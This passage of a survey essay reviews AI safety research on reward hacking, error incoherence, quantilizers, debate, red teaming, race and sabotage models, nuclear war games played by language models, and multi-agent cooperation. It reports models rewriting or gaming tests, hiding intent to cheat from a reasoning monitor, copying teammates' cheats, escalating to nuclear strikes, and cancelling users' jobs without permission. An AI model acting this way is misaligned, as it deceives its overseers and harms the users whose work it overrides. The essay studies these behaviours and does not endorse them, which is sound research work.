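A person who cared about saving a thousand lives would presumably write a better essay to save them, so the models' choices don't seem to express desires in the ordinary sense. But preferences do predict some behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' stated preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that utilities estimated from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did. A fitted utility function can therefore usefully summarize a model's choices in one setting,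 but it is weak evidence that the model will pursue the highest-ranked outcome in another.

### Wrong goals and scattered errors

When a capable model fails, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may not be consistently pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common by splitting models' errors into two parts. The split is easiest to see with squared error, which Wiener's predictor minimized and which the paper uses for some of its programming results. Averaged over many attempts:

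error = bias² + variance

Suppose a gun's shells always land 3 metres to the left of the target. Its bias is 3 and its variance is 0. If another gun's shells land 3 metres to the left half the time and 3 metres to the right the other half, its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. Both guns have an average squared error of 9, but only the first behaves as if it were aimed at the wrong spot. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first gun and 100% for the second. For multiple-choice questions, the paper mainly uses a different measure of error, which is based on the probabilities a model gives to the answers and also splits into bias and variance.

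The team gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini the same questions and programming tasks, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when the team compared long and short attempts at the same question. The results for model size were mixed. Larger versions of Qwen3 made more consistent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered errors on the hardest ones. The team concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

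RobertM objected on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that this measure is little help in judging danger. It is a ratio, so it can rise while a model gets better at everything. If bias² falls from 5 to 0.2 and variance from 5 to 0.8, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although total error falls by nine-tenths. In the discussion, one co-author of the paper agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. But Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, maintained that a model whose errors come mostly from variance would be much better to have, because any wrong goals it pursued would change from one run to the next.

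*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the finding about long reasoning. A short chain of plausible steps may lead to only a few of the possible answers, while a long one can lead to almost any. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

The paper's most important limit is that its tasks had known right answers, and the researchers did not think the models' training had aimed at anything else. They expect bias to dominate when the training objective is wrong, because a more capable model gets closer to whatever objective it has. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that long tasks make models steadily pursue goals nobody gave them, but it does not reduce concern about the case Wiener described, in which people train a machine on the wrong score.

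### Models that game their scores

Developers often train models on programming tasks because software tests can score the results automatically. A model can earn the score without solving the task, for example by rewriting the tests or by writing a program that just outputs the answers they check for. This is reward hacking, as was the trick of Eurisko's name-stealing heuristic.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes two findings from 2025 that show why reward hacking is hard to stop. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reward hacking learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks. Bowen Baker and colleagues used a second program to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, which worked until they made the program's output part of the reward. Under heavy training, models then kept cheating, but their written reasoning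 no longer showed the intent to cheat.

Vaid's 17 experiments tested whether cheating spreads between AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

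In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheats still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents cut the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the experimenter planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

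Training on a faulty score can produce a model that cheats without making it a score maximizer, and maximization doesn't explain Vaid's results well. The faulty test was the same for every agent, so an agent that cared only about passing it had as much reason to cheat alone as in a team. Ignorance of how to cheat explains only part of the difference between lone agents and teams. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author's name, the number who cheated rose from 4 of 60 to only 12 of 60. More cheated, 30 of 68, when they had no example to copy but read one added sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. The agents seem to have been responding to what others did and what the system allowed, much as officers in Vietnam did when their superiors accepted inflated body counts.

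### Whether an AI ought to maximize

Tan and colleagues argue that developers, if they have a choice, should not make maximizing expected utility the standard. An agent can avoid exploitation without ranking every pair of outcomes, as Thornley also argued. The theory also doesn't distinguish good preferences from bad ones, so a sadist with consistent preferences meets all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. People's preferences change and depend on the situation, so it is unclear which of them a machine should satisfy.

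Their alternative is to align each system with the standards of its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A program that prepares tax returns, for example, should do what a good accountant does. It should refuse to hide a client's income even if the client would prefer that, and it doesn't need to know the client's other preferences. A general assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant. There would be many systems under different rules instead of one powerful system that adds up everybody's preferences.

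Developers already do something similar when they write a constitution or specification for how a model should behave. Edelman and colleagues object that these documents can be vague and need constant patching as new cases arise, a difficulty Hitch would have recognized. They want richer models of values that include the reasons behind those values, but concede that such models are still mostly theoretical. Written principles don't necessarily remove the score. In Anthropic's original version of the method, a model judged which of two answers better fitted the principles, and the developers trained a reward model on those judgments.

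The best defence of utility functions starts from the fact that standards can conflict. A good assistant is honest and kind, but sometimes it can't be fully both. Its choice then implies a trade-off, just as an officer's choice of bomber implied a price for a life. If it makes such trade-offs inconsistently, it will sometimes give up a lot of one thing for a little of another, as the hospital in Yudkowsky's example did. A utility function makes the trade-off explicit, so people can inspect and correct it. It also lets a machine represent its uncertainty about what people want, as assistance games require.

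The economist John Harsanyi extended this defence to groups in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences, and society's, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Arrow's conclusion does not apply to this theorem because it uses the strength of preferences. The theorem does not supply the weights, so someone still has to choose them.

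The defence works well for a ministry comparing road-safety schemes, where officials can measure the main effects and answer for the weights they choose. It is much weaker as a plan for a general assistant, which will meet situations for which nobody has chosen weights. A defender can represent even the perfect accountant's behaviour with some utility function, but the same is true of a falling brick, so the representation doesn't help anyone design the accountant.

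### Quantilizers

A designer who distrusts a score can keep it and limit how hard the machine pursues it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposed a design called a quantilizer. It starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those human experts might take, and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

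Suppose that one in every 100,000 plans human share traders might come up with would earn a fortune by crashing the market, and that a trading program's score doesn't include crashes. A maximizer that finds such a plan will choose it. A quantilizer with *q* set at 1% never makes any plan more than 100 times as likely as it was among the traders, so its chance of crashing the market is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, if some harm averages *h* when people act, it averages at most *h*/*q* when the quantilizer does, even if the designers don't know what the harm is.

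Taylor's paper cites Simon's 1956 work on satisficing. Taylor considered satisficing too loosely defined to make a powerful machine safe, since the easiest action that is good enough might be to build a maximizer and let it do the job. A quantilizer, which chooses at random from the better actions an ordinary person might take, avoids this as long as people seldom build maximizers.

The protection weakens as the trading program makes more choices. If it makes 1,000 separate choices, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash is about 63%. A larger *q* is safer but yields less profit. If the range of actions is already harmful, it offers no safe starting point.

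Developers of language models use a method similar to quantilization when they have a model write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one. With 100 answers, the limit is the same as for a quantilizer set at 1%.

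## Opponents, races and war games in AI safety, 2016–2026

A quantilizer limits how hard a machine optimizes a flawed score. Another approach lets the machine optimize as hard as it can, but adds an opposing machine that is rewarded for exposing whatever the judge has missed.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning, so the game is zero-sum.

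In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of these points, because each debater gains by finding flaws in what the other says.

In principle, a debate can settle questions far too large for the judge to check. Suppose Alice gives a false total for a list of 1,024 expenses. Bob asks her for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to her false total, at least one of them is false, and Bob says which. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single expense, and the judge checks the receipt. Irving and colleagues used the same method to count prime numbers. They proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks could correctly answer any problem in PSPACE, the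 class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single system's answers can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

The designers oppose the debaters' interests so that the two won't cover for each other. Unlike Alchian and Williams in Flood and Dresher's trial, debaters have no joint winnings to share, so playing many debates doesn't change the best strategy. Debate's designers have to create a zero-sum game, since few problems come in that form, as Kovařík and Carey (2019) observed in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*

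However, zero-sum rewards don't guarantee that the debaters' interests are opposed. If both debaters preferred the judge to believe something false, they would share an interest that the rewards don't reflect.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) explores this case in a toy model with two possible answers, where the truth is slightly easier to support. The debaters choose their answers one after another, those on the winning side share the reward, and every debater slightly prefers the judge to be wrong. With two debaters, both tell the truth, because a lone liar would lose to a rival with slightly better evidence. With three, the side that has two debaters wins. If the first two disagree, the third decides the winner and picks the false answer. The others foresee this, so all three lie. Debaters also tell the truth in larger even-numbered groups and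 lie in larger odd-numbered ones. The judge in this model adds up evidence without asking why a debater selected it, so a more suspicious judge might get better answers.

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show where it holds. In their first test, a program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar chose three pixels each. But the liar had to name a wrong digit in advance and could not fake a pixel, whereas a liar who uses words can invent evidence.

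A liar can also give an argument so long and tangled that even an equally able rival can't find the mistake in it. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers rules that deal with it, but only for sufficiently stable problems, roughly those whose answers don't depend on tiny errors along the way.

The most encouraging evidence from training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. With no opponent, the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose as its accuracy fell. They added a critic, which earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and held up as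 training went on.

In early trials, though, the critic learned to exploit the judge too. It swayed the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. An opponent therefore protects a weak judge only if it can win more easily by exposing errors than by exploiting the judge's habits.

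In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps judges identify the truth. One debater defended a true statement about an unfamiliar technology and the other a false one. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing a single adviser argue for one side brought no improvement. Among language-model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Debate helped people, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so it is still a shaky basis for supervising a superhuman machine.

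*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) drops the contest and gives two agents the shared goal of producing answers that are safe but not needlessly cautious. This removes the critic's incentive to invent faults. But if the scorer has a weakness, both agents can now score higher by exploiting it.

Irving and colleagues modelled debate on programs that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves. The documented source of debate is therefore the tradition of game-playing programs that Shannon and Samuel began, rather than RAND's war games.

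### Red teams

The term "red team", by contrast, comes from Cold War games. In American exercises Blue was usually the United States and Red its enemy, as in Sigma II-64, where Rowen's side played North Vietnam. The colours date back at least to the Prussian Kriegsspiel, which used red and blue blocks. Officials came to use "red team" for a group that attacks its own side's plans, and computer security specialists later adopted it for people a company pays to break into its systems. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic published studies of red teaming for language models, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful answers.

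Rowen had to decide what Hanoi wanted, whereas someone who tests a chatbot imitates a malicious user and doesn't need a theory of what the chatbot wants. Some other safety methods are designed for the possibility that the model itself is working against its developers.

### Races and deterrence

*Racing to the Precipice*, published in a journal in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. To each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

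Suppose there are *n* teams, and none knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by about *d*/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than a rival's victory. The cut also costs it *d* in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. These balance when

*es*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*), or 1 if that is smaller.

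With μ = 1, two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) each choose a safety level of ½, so half of their races end in disaster. With four such teams, three-quarters of races do. If enmity falls to ½ in the two-team race, both teams choose complete safety.

Knowing more can make the race more dangerous. If the two bitter rivals can see each other's skill, the leader's level of safety can be no higher than its lead. The lead averages ⅓, so the chance of disaster rises from ½ to ⅔.

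Even at full enmity this is a mixed-motive game, because a disaster leaves both teams with nothing. At a safety level of ½, each team gets an average payoff of ¼. If both chose complete safety, each would average ½, but either could then gain by reducing its safety. The model assumes the enmity that produces this result, and it leaves out treaties and sabotage.

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Sabotage is central to their proposal. If a state seems about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals disable the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, by bombing data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says that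 states are already roughly in this position. It recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear and build data centres far from cities.

The name and the idea of a ladder of responses are both documented borrowings from nuclear strategy. The reasoning is mixed-motive, like Schelling's, because each state wants to stop its rivals but all of them want to avoid a war and an AI that nobody controls.

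Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, were among the plan's early critics. Critics doubt that a government would notice a rival's breakthrough in time, especially if it came from a better algorithm and not a bigger data centre. They also doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas this plan requires one side to strike first, and the two sides may disagree about when that moment has come.

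The size of the punishment matters too. Suppose a state values winning the race at 100 and would lose 20 if rivals wrecked its project. Racing is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 83%. If failure instead meant nuclear war and a loss of 1,000, a chance of failure just over 9% would deter it. A threat to wreck data centres therefore has to be far more reliable than a nuclear threat. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that large AI projects are hard to hide from spies and that governments can clarify the limits by talking. Their reply is more convincing for enormous data centres than for a new algorithm.

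### Language models on Kahn's ladder

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options, which Payne adapted from Kahn's ladder, ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

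Nuclear weapons went off in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), instead gives 95% as the rate of threats. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In open-ended games against other models, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time. When the scenario set a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of the time. A safety test without a deadline would have given a misleading picture of the model.

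The rules help to explain the violence. Payne's score was a zero-sum balance of territory, and the side that chose the higher rung generally gained. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more effective. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score included no penalty for deaths. Payne cites Schelling and tests his ideas about threats and credibility, but the scoring leaves out Schelling's main point, that enemies in a nuclear crisis can both lose. A model that won by escalating won the kind of victory on points that Wiener had warned about.

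The scenarios also gave the models reasons to escalate. In one, the side that strikes first "will likely survive and dominate", and in another, a state facing destruction must consider "all options".

A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes another rule. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a warning, there was a 5–15% chance of an accident, in which the game replaced the action with one up to three rungs higher, never lower. At 10% per action, the chance of at least one accident in ten such actions is 65%. Two of the three all-out wars were accidents that replaced less extreme choices by GPT-5.2, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A one-rung accident was also enough to turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike, so the rates of nuclear use partly reflect chance.

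Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues also found escalation in all five models they tested. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

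Models appeared less aggressive in a test that offered no territory to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single decisions in 76 escalation scenarios. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and even the model that used them most often did so in only 1.9%. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for just 43% of prompts, so it is risky to infer a model's settled character from a few games. This study and Payne's used partly different models and very different formats, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of Payne's scoring.

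Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a "category error" to treat games between models as war games, because war games are a way to study human judgment. Payne's results are evidence about models. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because they were trained on so much Schelling and Kahn, and so little about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. If so, Cold War strategists influenced these models through the training text, though nobody intended this. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require training a model without the strategists' books.

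### War games about AI

People also play war games about AI. Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and others developed Intelligence Rising, in which players lead governments and AI companies. The players invest in research, make policy, and negotiate with or spy on one another, while facilitators decide the results, partly by rolling dice. In 2024 the organizers reviewed 43 games played over four years. They reported that races made the imagined world less stable, that players often reached international agreements which later came under strain, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation.

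The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Players in the exercises take roles such as the American president or the head of an AI company, and one plays the AI systems. The group lists these games among the scenario's sources, along with trends and experts' comments.

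Such games can reveal a move that a lone author would have missed, or show officials how little time they might have, but they are weak evidence that the future will go the same way. Suppose a player thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research by a certain year. If the organizers have written that pace of progress into the rules, it will happen in the game whether or not it would happen in reality. Her estimate should therefore still be 30% afterwards, even if the game is repeated 25 times with the same assumption.

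The players' choices are better evidence, but only of what those people do when nothing real is at stake. Playing an AI system is harder than playing Moscow was for the Americans at RAND, who could at least study how Soviet leaders had behaved. Neither Intelligence Rising nor the *AI 2027* exercise is zero-sum, because every player can lose.

### Cooperative AI

In 2020 Allan Dafoe and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind, proposed a research programme called cooperative AI. They argued that researchers had concentrated on zero-sum games such as chess, Go and poker, although most of life involves mixed motives. They wanted machines that could understand others, take part in institutions, communicate and make credible commitments, the last two of which Schelling had studied. They also warned that these abilities could help machines collude or coerce, and collusion between two debaters would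 defeat the purpose of a debate.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured how well recent models cooperate when each works for a different person. The users' goals partly competed, unlike those of the players in an assistance game. In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could send messages and 7% when they couldn't.

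Many of the failures came from inaction. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. But GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually earned a higher total, because the score counted the value of finished work but not a user's annoyance at losing a job without being asked.

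Adding an agent to lead the team improved the results at every team size. In a second setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, and clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The teams therefore seem to have struggled more from a lack of clear procedures and leadership than from unwillingness to cooperate. Using a single agent doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to tell it how to weigh its users' requests against one another.

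Agents can also fail to coordinate because they are too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents the same record of past results. For one model, the groups averaged 6.00 completions. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Unlike the attacker in the raid on North and South, these agents had no enemy trying to predict their choices, but they still did better when arbitrary numbers led them to choose differently.
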